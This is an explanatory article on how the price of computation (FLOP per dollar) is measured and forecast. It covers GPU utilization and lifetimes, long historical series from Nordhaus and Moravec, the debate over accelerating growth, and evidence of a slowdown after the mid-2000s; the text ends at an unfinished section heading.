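# Hardware Price-Performance: How Fast Computation Has Become Cheaper and How Its Future Price Is Forecast

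## What FLOP per dollar measures

Hardware price-performance is the amount of computation that a dollar buys. It has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, rising by a similar percentage each year. AI researchers usually state it in floating-point operations, because training or running a modern AI model consists almost entirely of them. Some of their estimates imply that it doubles every year and a half, and others imply that it doubles every four or five years. The estimates differ partly because the growth rate has varied between periods and between kinds of chip, but a good part of the gap comes from differences in units and definitions.

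Forecasters multiply FLOP per dollar by what a developer will spend on training a model to estimate the computation available for that model. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI progress, built a 2023 forecasting model around this calculation and then scaled the result up to account for better algorithms. Spending matters at least as much as hardware. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the computation behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, far faster than cheaper chips alone would allow.

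### Counts, speeds and prices

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers, and it serves as a unit of work done. FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, is a unit of speed. The two differ as kilometers differ from kilometers per hour, but the notation in the literature is inconsistent. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) write "FLOPs" for a count and "FLOP/s" for a rate in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, while the product page of their employer, the chip designer NVIDIA, lists speeds in "teraFLOPS", meaning trillions of operations per second.

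Matrix multiplication, the main calculation in AI, shows the difference. Multiplying a grid of numbers with M rows and K columns by another with K rows and N columns takes about 2 × M × N × K FLOP, because each of the M × N entries in the answer needs K multiplications and about K additions. For two square grids with 4,096 numbers on a side, that is about 137 billion FLOP. NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) for data centers, could do this in about 0.14 milliseconds at full speed.

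"Full speed" here means peak performance, which engineers calculate from a chip's design rather than measure. The H100 has 132 processor blocks, each with tensor cores (units specialized for multiplying matrices) that can together perform 4,096 operations per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers (the FP16 format). At about 1.83 billion cycles per second, this comes to 989 trillion FLOP/s, or roughly 10¹⁵.

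NVIDIA's product page lists twice as much, 1,979 trillion, because it assumes "sparsity", a feature that lets the chip skip half the multiplications when enough of a model's numbers are zero in a regular pattern. NVIDIA (2022) gave rounded, preliminary versions of both figures side by side when it announced the chip. Using the higher figure when sparsity doesn't apply overstates the chip's price-performance by a factor of two. The choice of number format can change the result much more.

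Price-performance, in FLOP/s per dollar, is peak speed divided by purchase price. Epoch AI uses estimated H100 prices of $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. At $30,000, the H100 provides 3.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar.

### From speed to computation: one H100

That is still a speed. How much computation the dollar buys depends on how long the chip runs and how much of its peak speed real work achieves. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) gives the conversion:

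FLOP per dollar = (peak FLOP/s ÷ price) × utilization × working life in seconds

Utilization is the share of peak performance that a real workload reaches. With 40% utilization and a working life of four years, the sum for one H100 runs as follows:

- 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ÷ $30,000 = 3.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar
- 3.3 × 10¹⁰ × 0.4 = 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar in actual use
- 1.3 × 10¹⁰ × 126 million seconds = 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar

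This is the chip alone, before electricity, servers and networking, and a customer who rents pays on different terms.

The 40% is a fair figure for a well-run training job on this hardware. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1, a large language model that Meta trained on H100s. But Pedersen and colleagues found that training jobs on a group of large internal clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks, below the 35% to 50% that they describe as healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported a figure, and some were wrong. One job on 288 GPUs reported 54%, but the chips' own counters showed 26%. The formula also assumes that the chip never sits idle between jobs, which is optimistic.

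The four-year lifetime is also a judgment. Epoch AI measured how long chip designs stay in use for the largest training runs, from the chip's release to the publication of the last such model. Among five designs starting with NVIDIA's V100, the median was 3.9 years and the range 2.3 to 4.5. A chip no longer used for the largest runs can still do other work, so its useful life may be longer. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spread the cost of such hardware over roughly five or six years in their accounts. Fortune (2026) reports that a critic named Brightman disagrees, arguing from profitability data that AI hardware loses its economic value in about three years. *Current FLOPS prices*, by the research group AI Impacts, also used three years to calculate the cost of computation at 2017 prices.

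The assumed utilization and lifetime can change FLOP per dollar more than fourfold, even for the same chip at the same price. The $30,000 chip yields 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar at 20% utilization over three years, and 2.7 × 10¹⁸ at 43% over six years. Epoch AI's 2023 cost study assumed 35% over two years, which would give 7 × 10¹⁷.

These two factors matter much less for the growth rate, as long as they stay constant. Halving utilization in every year halves the whole curve but doesn't change its growth rate. The 2023 cost study makes this point about its own projections, expressing more confidence in the growth than in any dollar figure. But either factor can change. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a steady utilization of 21% for a training run on NVIDIA's newer B300, which has a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s. That peak is 2.3 times the H100's, but at 21% utilization against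 40% for the H100, the B300 delivers only about 1.2 times as much computation. One training run is weak evidence about a generation of chips, and its engineers may well improve on that utilization, but it shows that lower utilization can cancel much of a gain in peak performance.

A chip's working life can depend on how fast hardware improves, because faster progress gives owners a reason to replace chips sooner. Epoch AI's forecasting model sets the life of a typical GPU, in years, at 1.2 ÷ (r + 0.1), where r is the annual growth in speed. Under this formula, a chip lasts three years at 30% growth and would last twelve if progress stopped. FLOP per dollar therefore gains less than FLOP/s per dollar when hardware progress speeds up, and longer lives make up part of the loss when it slows.

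### Growth rates, doubling times and tenfold times

Authors state the same trend as a percentage per year, a doubling time, a tenfold time or a number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. If price-performance grows by a fraction g each year, then:

- doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g)
- tenfold time = ln 10 ÷ ln(1 + g), which is 3.32 doubling times
- orders of magnitude per year = 1 ÷ tenfold time

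Growth of 49% a year, for instance, gives 0.693 ÷ 0.399, or a doubling every 1.7 years.

| Trend | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) | Tenfold time (years) | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25-fold every 5 years | 90% | 1.1 | 3.6 | 625-fold |
| Tenfold every 4 years | 78% | 1.2 | 4 | 316-fold |
| 49% a year | 49% | 1.7 | 5.8 | 54-fold |
| Doubling every 2 years | 41% | 2 | 6.6 | 32-fold |
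| Doubling every 2.5 years | 32% | 2.5 | 8.3 | 16-fold |
| Tenfold every 10 years | 26% | 3.0 | 10 | 10-fold |
| Tenfold every 16 years | 15% | 4.8 | 16 | 4.2-fold |

A small change in doubling time makes a large difference to the gain over a decade. Lengthening it from two years to two and a half halves the gain.

The three rows for tenfold gains come from published estimates. In 2017 AI Impacts found that the cheapest GPU computation was improving about tenfold every 10 to 16 years, whereas computing power per dollar had improved tenfold every four years over the preceding quarter century. At 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, $100 million of chips provides 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After ten years of tenfold gains every four years, the same budget would buy about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If each tenfold gain took 16 years, it would buy 7 × 10²⁶, about 75 times less.

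### Fitting a trend

Chips do not sit on a smooth curve. They arrive in generations, and cheap and expensive models appear side by side. To get a rate out of such data, analysts take the logarithm of each chip's price-performance and plot it against the release date. Exponential growth then becomes a straight line:

log₁₀(price-performance) = a + b × date

The slope b is the growth in orders of magnitude per year. The crudest way to find it is to compare two endpoints. AI Impacts reproduces a long series of instructions per second per dollar in which the logarithm rose from about −0.7 to 2.8 in the first fourteen years of this century. That rise of 3.5 orders of magnitude works out to 0.25 a year, or tenfold every four years. Linear regression uses all the points and finds the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to them.

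Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, in a 2022 analysis for Epoch AI, fitted such a line to 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The slope was 0.122 orders of magnitude per year, which means a doubling every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. The interval describes how precisely these data determine the doubling time. If the chips scattered at random around a true straight line and the sample were redrawn many times, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true doubling time.

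Individual chips scatter much more widely than the confidence interval for the doubling time suggests, and future chips may not follow the trend. The interval also doesn't account for error from choosing the wrong chips. When Hobbhahn and Besiroglu kept only the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years, outside the interval for the full set. Even when an interval is narrow, it is important to check first which chips were included.

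Epoch AI's latest estimate, the 49% a year in the table, uses quarters rather than individual chips as data points. Each point is the combined performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter divided by what buyers spent on them, an average that weights each chip by the money spent on it. The twelve quarters from 2023 to 2025 give a 90% interval of 36% to 66% a year, or doubling times of 2.3 to 1.4 years. Epoch AI calculated this interval by bootstrapping, which means resampling the data many times, refitting the line to each resample and looking at the spread of slopes.

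The straight line is a rough summary of those three years. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Because the series has so few points and one big jump, the average growth rate depends heavily on the start and end dates.

### Which dollars

Nominal prices are the prices buyers paid at the time. To compare prices across years, analysts use a price index, called the deflator, to convert them into the dollars of a single year. When prices in general are rising, converting to today's dollars raises the prices of older chips, so price-performance grows faster after adjusting for inflation than in nominal terms. In Epoch AI's data, the nominal rate is 45% a year and the adjusted rate is 49%. Over a decade, those rates would produce gains of 41-fold and 54-fold.

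In the same data, the H100's inflation-adjusted price-performance rose by 25% between early 2023 and late 2025, though the chip did not change. Its estimated price fell from $30,000 to $26,000, which accounts for a gain of about 15%, and inflation accounts for a further 8% or so.

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a widely used chart series, adjusts for inflation using US consumer prices. It explains that no comprehensive index exists for the goods and services that AI developers buy. Our World in Data chose consumer prices after some debate, because they reflect what else the money could have bought. Epoch AI also uses consumer prices.

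A quality-adjusted price index for computers, which tracks the price of a machine of constant quality, would be a poor choice for deflating chip prices because it already includes the improvement being measured. If the index halves every two years, FLOP per dollar that doubles every two years would look flat after deflation.

### Related measures

Moore's law and Huang's law are better known than price-performance trends, but neither measures price-performance. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It leaves out price and counts transistors rather than operations. Huang's law, named after NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang, describes growth in the speed of GPUs, which he put at a "25x improvement every 5 years". When chips get more expensive, price-performance improves less than speed. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's GB300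 has roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016, in a measure that multiplies operations by the bits in each number. The GB300 also costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so the gain per dollar is about 37-fold.

Energy efficiency, measured in FLOP/s per watt, affects running costs and how many chips a power supply can support. It does not necessarily improve as fast as performance per dollar of purchase price. A 2019 analysis of more than 4,000 GPU models by Sun and colleagues, which Epoch AI cites, found that energy efficiency doubled every three to four years.

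Hardware price-performance is most easily confused with the price of running an AI model at a fixed level of capability, which falls much faster than hardware prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They then looked only at models whose weights anyone can download and run, assuming that competition leaves little markup on these, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a factor of about 3 a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. Hardware contributed a factor of only about 1.3 a year, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which reuses their breakdown. The estimate for algorithms depends on this hardware rate, and assuming 1.49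 instead of 1.3 would lower it by about an eighth.

The larger number calls for caution too. Epoch AI also gives a range of 5 to 10 times a year, but warns that tests may overstate the abilities of small models trained to imitate larger ones. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the price of running models at constant quality falls by about 70% a year, but the average price that customers pay falls by only 17% because they keep moving to more capable models.

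## The fall in computing costs since the nineteenth century

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's GPU data begin in 2006. To measure the trend over a longer period, researchers have to compare chips with older kinds of computer and, before the 1940s, with adding machines and clerks doing sums by hand. The economist William Nordhaus made the most careful attempt, in two papers. *The Progress of Computing* (2001) compared 107 devices, and *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) expanded the set to 253. In the later paper, the inflation-adjusted price of a standard computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, with almost all of the fall coming after 1945.

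### One scale for clerks and chips

Nordhaus sorts the devices into seven overlapping technologies: manual calculation, mechanical calculators, electromechanical machines, relays (switches that an electromagnet opens and closes), vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors. No single test works for all of them, because the tabulating machine that processed the 1890 US census could only count, while benchmarks from 2000 include chess and fluid dynamics. He therefore uses different measures for different periods and links them.

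Addition time is the basic measure for the early devices. To compare them with later machines, Nordhaus used a formula by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University:

computing power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

The numerator is roughly the number of bits of information that one operation handles. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. Nordhaus set the scale so that a person working by hand scores one. This person adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80. A five-digit number holds about 16.6 bits, and Nordhaus assumes the person has 3.3 bits of memory, or one digit. The numerator is then 6 + 1.7 + 8.3 = 16 and the denominator is (49 + 80) ÷ 8 = 16.1, which gives a score of about one.

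Speed estimates for early devices come from scattered sources. In a 1909 test by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk with an adding machine was six times as fast as one without. For the abacus, Nordhaus used the requirements of Japanese licensing exams and a 1946 contest in Tokyo, in which a Japanese champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator. Compared with a person working by hand, the champion was about four and a half times as fast, and someone with the lowest license was only about 10% faster.

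For computers built between the Second World War and the early 1970s, Nordhaus relied on Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, whose formula also counts the time a machine spends on input and output. According to The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016), Knight's two papers covered 225 computers from 1944 to 1963 and another 63 from 1963 to 1967. For each computer, Knight gave the operations per second and the seconds of computer time that a dollar could rent, since few customers bought a machine outright.

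Later ratings come from MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and then from benchmarks that time a computer on real programs. The VAX 11-780, a common reference machine, is rated at 1 MIPS by convention and scores about 150 million on Nordhaus's scale. A computer ten times as fast as the VAX on a modern benchmark therefore scores about 1.5 billion.

Linking so many measures could let errors build up, so Nordhaus checked the result directly. The economist Ray Fair had an ordinary Dell computer do 100 billion multiplications, which took 60 seconds, and a trillion additions, which took 315 seconds. By Moravec's formula, this made the Dell 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as powerful as a person working by hand. The linked index had put it at 4.1 × 10¹¹, a small difference over eleven orders of magnitude. The check covers only simple arithmetic. On WorldBench, a test of everyday office software, performance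 per dollar grew by 52% a year between 1992 and 2002, compared with 62% on Nordhaus's own measure.

Nordhaus calculated the hourly cost of owning a machine to convert its purchase price into a cost per computation. In the 2007 paper, he assumed that interest and depreciation each come to 10% of the price per year, spread over 2,000 hours of use. A $1,000 computer then costs 10 cents an hour, plus operating costs. In the 2001 paper, he assumed 30% depreciation, which would make it 20 cents. Because he applied the same assumption to every machine within each paper, the choice has little effect on the growth rate. A million standard computations took 278 hours by hand and cost about $460 in 2006 dollars. By 2006, a computer did them for 6 × 10⁻¹¹ dollars.

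These costs are for whole computers, whereas most AI research uses chip prices. In late 2005, an $809 Dell computer contained a $218 Intel processor. Nordhaus estimated that counting only the computing parts would raise the annual price decline over four decades from 45% to 48%.

### The break around the Second World War

Nordhaus's 2007 paper gives logarithmic growth rates, which are yearly changes in the natural logarithm of the price. At a rate of 69%, the price halves every year. The rates below come from a regression on 235 devices, with a slope that can change in 1945 and every ten years after. The halving and tenfold times follow from these rates.

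| Period | Fall in price per year (logarithmic) | Halving time (years) | Tenfold time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | No clear trend | No clear trend |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 | 10.7 |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 | 3.8 |

The rate at which computing costs fell before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even the best machines of that time were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person working by hand. The data best fit a break in the trend in 1944, although they don't rule out the years on either side. Prices then fell quickly for two decades before Gordon Moore made his observation about transistors in 1965.

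The two papers give different average growth rates since the war mostly because they use different conventions. The 2001 paper gives 55% a year since 1940, while the 2007 paper gives 45% since 1945. The 2007 figure is a logarithmic rate, equivalent to ordinary growth of 57% a year, so both figures amount to a tenfold gain about every five years.

The estimates differ, however, for individual decades. In the 2001 paper, progress was slowest in the 1960s, when prices fell by 17% a year, while in the 2007 regression the slow period is 1975 to 1985. Nordhaus couldn't determine when the slowdown happened or what caused it. With only a few hundred devices spread over a century, a ten-year rate depends heavily on which machines are in the sample and which year the period begins.

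### Moravec's data and Kurzweil's plot

Much of the data in Nordhaus's 2001 paper came from Moravec, whose own results differed. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec plotted the MIPS that $1,000 could buy for 150 machines from 1900 to 1997. He wrote that calculators had become a thousand times as fast as hand calculation by 1940, and that the computation available at a given cost then rose a millionfold by 1980. Capacity doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months in the late 1990s.

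Moravec estimated a thousandfold gain before the war, at least ten times what Nordhaus later found. Nordhaus had asked how the performance figures for the earliest machines were derived and got no useful reply. With help from Eric Weese at Yale, he traced at least partial data for 10 of the 18 earliest systems. By 2007 the pair had data on 32 technologies from before 1940, but Nordhaus considered the data reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for the same early machine differed by up to a factor of three.

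The best-known plot of this kind, by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, shows calculations per second per $1,000 from 1900 on and divides the century into five "paradigms": electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. It doesn't independently confirm Moravec's results, because Kurzweil's list of sources, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, includes Moravec's processor data and his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014) decided against using a later version of Kurzweil's plot because they could not find its data sources or tell whether it adjusted for inflation.

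Moravec's extrapolation held up fairly well for a while. Grace (2015) read his graph as implying a price of about $1 per billion FLOP/s in 2015, when the actual price was about $3.

### Estimates since the 1940s

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared Nordhaus's 2001 results with three other long series. In a 2008 study of the hardware needed to simulate a brain, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used a database of computer prices compiled by John McCallum. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended a series by the engineers Koh and Magee to 2014, using prices and speeds from hardware websites. The third series was Wikipedia's list of the cheapest hardware that could reach a billion FLOP/s.

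| Series | Measure per dollar | Period | Tenfold time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 2001 | Standard operations per second | 1940–2001 | About 5 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | MIPS | Since the 1940s | 5.6 |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | MIPS | 1940–2014 | 5.2 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOP/s | Since the 1940s | 7.7 |
| Wikipedia | FLOP/s | 54 years to 2015 | 3.9 |

The agreement on about five years is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the estimates rely on the same source. Koh and Magee's data come largely from Moravec, as do many of Nordhaus's. Sandberg and Bostrom's data seem more independent, but AI Impacts suspected that they also came from similar sources.

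AI Impacts had little confidence in the Wikipedia list. The list has only two entries from before 1990, and AI Impacts could not substantiate its 2015 price in half an hour of searching. That price was less than a tenth of the lowest it could find elsewhere. AI Impacts therefore chose Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 7.7 years for the long-run growth of FLOP/s per dollar.

Progress was faster in the latest decades of all four series, with computing costs falling tenfold every 3.5 to 4 years. AI Impacts based its estimate of about four years for the quarter century before 2015 on these rates. Only the Wikipedia list and Muehlhauser and Rieber's series go beyond 2002, so there is much less evidence for the second half of that period.

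### Why instructions and floating-point operations differ

Sandberg and Bostrom got a tenfold time of 5.6 years for MIPS per dollar and 7.7 years for FLOP/s per dollar from the same database. Part of the reason is that a MIPS rating counts every instruction a processor carries out. Many instructions only move a number, compare two numbers or jump to another part of the program. For a single type of instruction, the formula is:

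MIPS = clock rate ÷ (cycles per instruction × 10⁶)

A processor that completes 100 million cycles per second and needs four cycles per instruction runs at 25 MIPS. Its FLOP/s depends on its design. A processor without special circuits for decimal numbers has to build each floating-point multiplication out of many simple instructions. If it needs 50, adding a floating-point unit that multiplies in one step could raise its FLOP/s fiftyfold without changing its MIPS. Making the processor faster at moving and comparing whole numbers would raise its MIPS but not its FLOP/s.

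The MIPS and FLOP/s figures also come from different tests. From the mid-1980s, engineers usually derived MIPS ratings from Dhrystone, a short program that works with whole numbers. Sandberg and Bostrom's FLOP/s figures come from LINPACK, which times a computer solving a large set of linear equations.

For machines with both ratings, Sandberg and Bostrom found that FLOP/s grew in proportion to MIPS raised to the power 0.89, so a thousandfold gain in MIPS corresponds to about a 470-fold gain in FLOP/s. This would lengthen the tenfold time from 5.6 years to 6.3, which accounts for only about a third of the gap. The rest probably comes from the sample. Fewer machines have LINPACK scores, so the 95% confidence interval for the tenfold time is wider for FLOP/s per dollar (6.5 to 9.2 years) than for MIPS per dollar (5.3 to 5.9 years). FLOP/s is the more relevant measure for AI, but the long-run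 data on it are worse.

### The argument for faster-than-exponential growth

Moravec and Kurzweil argued that the doubling time for computation per dollar has been getting shorter, so that even on a logarithmic scale the trend curves upward. Kurzweil described it as a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. As a forecast, the argument has four premises:

1. Calculators and computers since 1900 provide the same good, so a single curve can describe them all.
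2. Each technology improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and a new one takes over before the old one stalls.
3. The doubling time has shortened steadily across these changes.
4. New technologies will keep arriving soon enough for it to go on shortening.

Nordhaus's check with the Dell supports using a single scale, at least for arithmetic. If anything, the scale understates progress, because no machine available in 1900, at any price, could do most of what a modern computer does.

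The investor Steve Jurvetson argued in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) that progress came from a succession of technologies. He wrote that each point on Kurzweil's plot was an attempt to build the best computer possible at the time, and that neither the Great Depression nor the world wars had changed the long-term trend. Nordhaus's results contradict him on the Second World War, because the rapid fall in prices began then. They also cast doubt on the idea that progress depends on switching technologies, because prices fell fastest between 1985 and 1995, well into the microprocessor era.

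Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested whether doubling times have shortened. They used Koh and Magee's data on information storage, data transmission and computing speed, with and without cost, which gave them six series. They kept only the record-setters, meaning machines that beat everything before them, and fitted this curve:

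y(t) = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, α and β set the level and the pace, and λ determines the shape of the curve. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by 0.69 × |λ| years every year until it reaches zero, when performance would be infinite. At λ = −0.1, for instance, the doubling time gets about 0.7 years shorter each decade. Nagy and colleagues found a negative λ in all six series and could reject a constant doubling time in each.

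That result rules out a single straight line on a logarithmic scale, but not two straight lines with a bend between them. Nagy and colleagues' two-piece exponential scored better than their curve in five of the six series, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Kurzweil's double exponential scored worse than their curve in four of the six. The differences were too small to establish which model was best. Nagy and colleagues doubted that the two-piece exponential would predict well, because the growth rate could change again.

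Exponential and accelerating trends lead to very different forecasts. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a forum post, added one recent graphics card to Kurzweil's plot, drew a curve through the points by eye and got a current doubling time of 0.93 years. It attributes the slower estimates of two to three years to the flattening of a single technology, the GPU. The post forecasts that computation will become about ten times cheaper by 2030 if the trend is exponential, and closer to a thousand times cheaper if it is accelerating.

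The thousandfold figure is very rough. A steady doubling time of 0.93 years would give a gain of about 180-fold in seven years, but a thousandfold gain requires an average doubling time of 0.7 years. The author admits not knowing what technology would deliver it, and relies instead on the curve having held for 123 years.

### Dropping the pre-electronic machines

Much of the upward bend in the long plots comes from the slow decades before 1940, for which the data are poorest. If Moravec was right that calculation became a thousand times faster before the war, the plot bends fairly smoothly. In Nordhaus's data, it is nearly flat until the mid-1940s and then turns sharply upward. AI Impacts read Muehlhauser and Rieber's series as showing a tenfold gain every 20 years before the 1940s, which lies between the two. The shape of the early curve depends on a few dozen devices whose speeds are uncertain.

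Some acceleration remains in the electronic era. Nordhaus found that prices fell by 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 64% a year after that, in logarithmic terms. But the doubling time didn't shorten steadily, as it would have under a double exponential. In the regression, progress slowed in four of the five steps from one period to the next, and the jump in 1985 is the only change since the war that is clearly statistically significant. Sandberg and Bostrom found a similar pattern when they fitted 20-year stretches of McCallum's data. The time needed for a tenfold improvement rose from roughly 4.4 years to 8.7 and then fell to 3.5.

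More recent data fit the argument less well. Moravec's doubling time had reached 12 months by the late 1990s and, if the argument were right, should be well below that by now. Instead it was three to five years in AI Impacts' GPU data for the 2010s and 1.7 years in Epoch AI's latest estimate. A defender could answer, as in the forum post, that these figures describe one technology nearing the end of its improvement. That may be true, but the claim then becomes a prediction about an unnamed successor technology.

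What the postwar data do support is an unusually fast period from about 1985 to the early 2000s.

### Whether one machine can represent its year

Plots that cover a long period often have only one or two machines for a given year, and the choice of machine can matter a lot. The Tokyo champion and the holder of the lowest license used the same kind of abacus, but a plot based on the champion's speed would place the abacus about four times higher. Both Moravec and Nordhaus found that prices for the same amount of computation varied widely among early devices and much less in the 1990s. Moravec attributed the decrease in variation to competition, which drove poor machines off the market sooner.

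The fastest machine of its day is often a poor guide to the price of computation. IBM's Blue Horizon supercomputer had a list price of $50 million in 2002, or about $30,000 per billion FLOP/s. That was roughly 34 times what the same speed cost in a Dell personal computer two years later. The speed of the world's top supercomputer grew by 87% a year between 1993 and 2006, but builders can increase speed by adding processors without making computation cheaper. Sandberg and Bostrom fitted separate trends to computers in different price ranges and found that a tenfold improvement took between 4.3 and 7.1 years, with the cheapest computers improving fastest.

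Nagy and colleagues kept only the machines that set records, so they didn't need data on every ordinary machine. That choice also made the series vulnerable to errors, because a figure that is too high becomes a false record and hides the real ones that follow. They had to remove a 2001 server, for example, after Magee confirmed that its figures were wrong.

The forum post's only addition for 2023 was AMD's RX 7600, a $270 gaming card that runs at 21.4 trillion FLOP/s, or 7.9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. The author later added a table in which other chips range from about 5 × 10¹⁰ to 1.3 × 10¹¹, partly because the table mixes number formats. A former chip designer replied with prices from Wikipedia's list. By these figures, a hundredfold gain took six years up to 2003, nine years up to 2012 and eleven years up to the RX 7600, so the doubling time lengthened from 0.9 years to 1.7. AI Impacts'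 doubts about an earlier version of the list apply to these figures too, but the post's extension of the plot rests on even fewer data points.

A 2.5-fold difference between machines of the same year barely affects a rate measured over many decades. If the true doubling time is two years, choosing a machine that is 2.5 times too good or too bad at one end of a 60-year period gives an estimate between 1.9 and 2.1 years. Over five years, the same error gives an estimate between 1.3 and 4.2 years.

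## Whether progress slowed after the mid-2000s

Computation got cheaper unusually fast between about 1985 and the early 2000s, and researchers have since disagreed about whether that pace continued. AI Impacts studied GPU prices. Economists debated the prices of Intel's processors, because the official US price index for such chips had almost stopped falling.

There is strong evidence that the speed of individual processors grew more slowly after the mid-2000s. Performance per dollar for buyers of ordinary computers very probably grew more slowly too, although economists disagree about how much it slowed. The data are too patchy to tell whether the price of computation as a whole also fell more slowly.

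### AI Impacts' GPU data

AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) estimates that price-performance has improved tenfold only every 10 to 16 years, compared with about every four years before. AI Impacts used two datasets on GPUs, which were by then much cheaper per FLOP/s than other hardware.

The first dataset combines launch prices with peak speeds for 32-bit numbers (FP32), mostly from Wikipedia's lists of NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs and Intel's Xeon Phi processors. AI Impacts plotted these and judged that the best price-performance had risen by between half an order of magnitude in eight years and a full order of magnitude in ten years. The range of 10 to 16 years per order of magnitude comes from these two readings of one graph, so it isn't a confidence interval.

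The second dataset uses scores from Passmark, which makes software for testing computers. AI Impacts collected archived copies of Passmark's list of the most cost-effective GPUs and followed the 95th percentile of the top 50, because the very best entries appeared and vanished erratically. Performance per dollar at that percentile doubled every 3.7 years, or grew tenfold every 12 years. The rough agreement between the two datasets is meaningful because they use different performance measures and different prices. In Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's later fit to a larger set of GPUs, performance per dollar grew tenfold about every eight years, which is faster but still only half the earlier rate.

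Neither dataset showed progress slowing between 2011 and 2017, so any slowdown must have come earlier. But performance per dollar on 64-bit numbers didn't improve for five years and then got worse. AI Impacts disregarded this because it thought designers were trading 64-bit speed, which most GPU buyers didn't need, for 32-bit speed.

Grace (2017) points out that a plot covering ten or fifteen orders of magnitude can look fine even if each point is accurate only to within a factor of three, but that half an order of magnitude of recent progress could be lost in that much noise. Such errors can hide a slowdown or create the appearance of one. Suppose price-performance appears to have risen tenfold between two chips released six years apart. The true tenfold time could be about 12 years if the older chip's price-performance was understated by a factor of three, or about four years if it was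 overstated by the same factor.

AI Impacts ran into many errors. Versions of the Geekbench benchmark seemed to disagree by a factor of five, and some sources gave figures in "FLOPS" without explaining how they were measured. The researchers usually found mistakes by tracing the cause of an unbelievable result, so they warned that the remaining errors would tend to favor results they found believable. Grace concluded only tentatively that progress had slowed.

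### Processor speed

The slowdown is clearest in the speed of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run most software. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry body, publishes tests that time processors on real programs. Economist Kenneth Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* (2021) uses these tests to estimate how quickly Intel's desktop processors improved. His growth rates are below, with the doubling times they imply.

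| Period | Whole-number programs | Floating-point programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 58% a year (1.5 years) | 64% a year (1.4 years) |
| 2000–2004 | 33% a year (2.4 years) | 34% a year (2.4 years) |
| 2005–2012 | 17% a year (4.4 years) | 25% a year (3.1 years) |
| 2013–2016 | 17% a year (4.4 years) | 24% a year (3.2 years) |

Clock speeds stalled around 2004 because faster chips ran too hot, and Intel began putting several processor cores on each chip instead. Extra cores speed up a program only if it can divide its work among them. SPEC also has tests that run many copies of a program at once, so extra cores raise the scores more. Growth in those scores also slowed, from 62–72% a year in the late 1990s to about 25% after 2005.

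The economists on the other side of the price dispute agree that performance growth slowed. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, report that performance grew by 60% a year in the 1990s, 41% from 2000 to 2004 and 29% from 2004 to 2013. But this doesn't settle what happened to price-performance, because chips could also have become cheaper.

### The official price index

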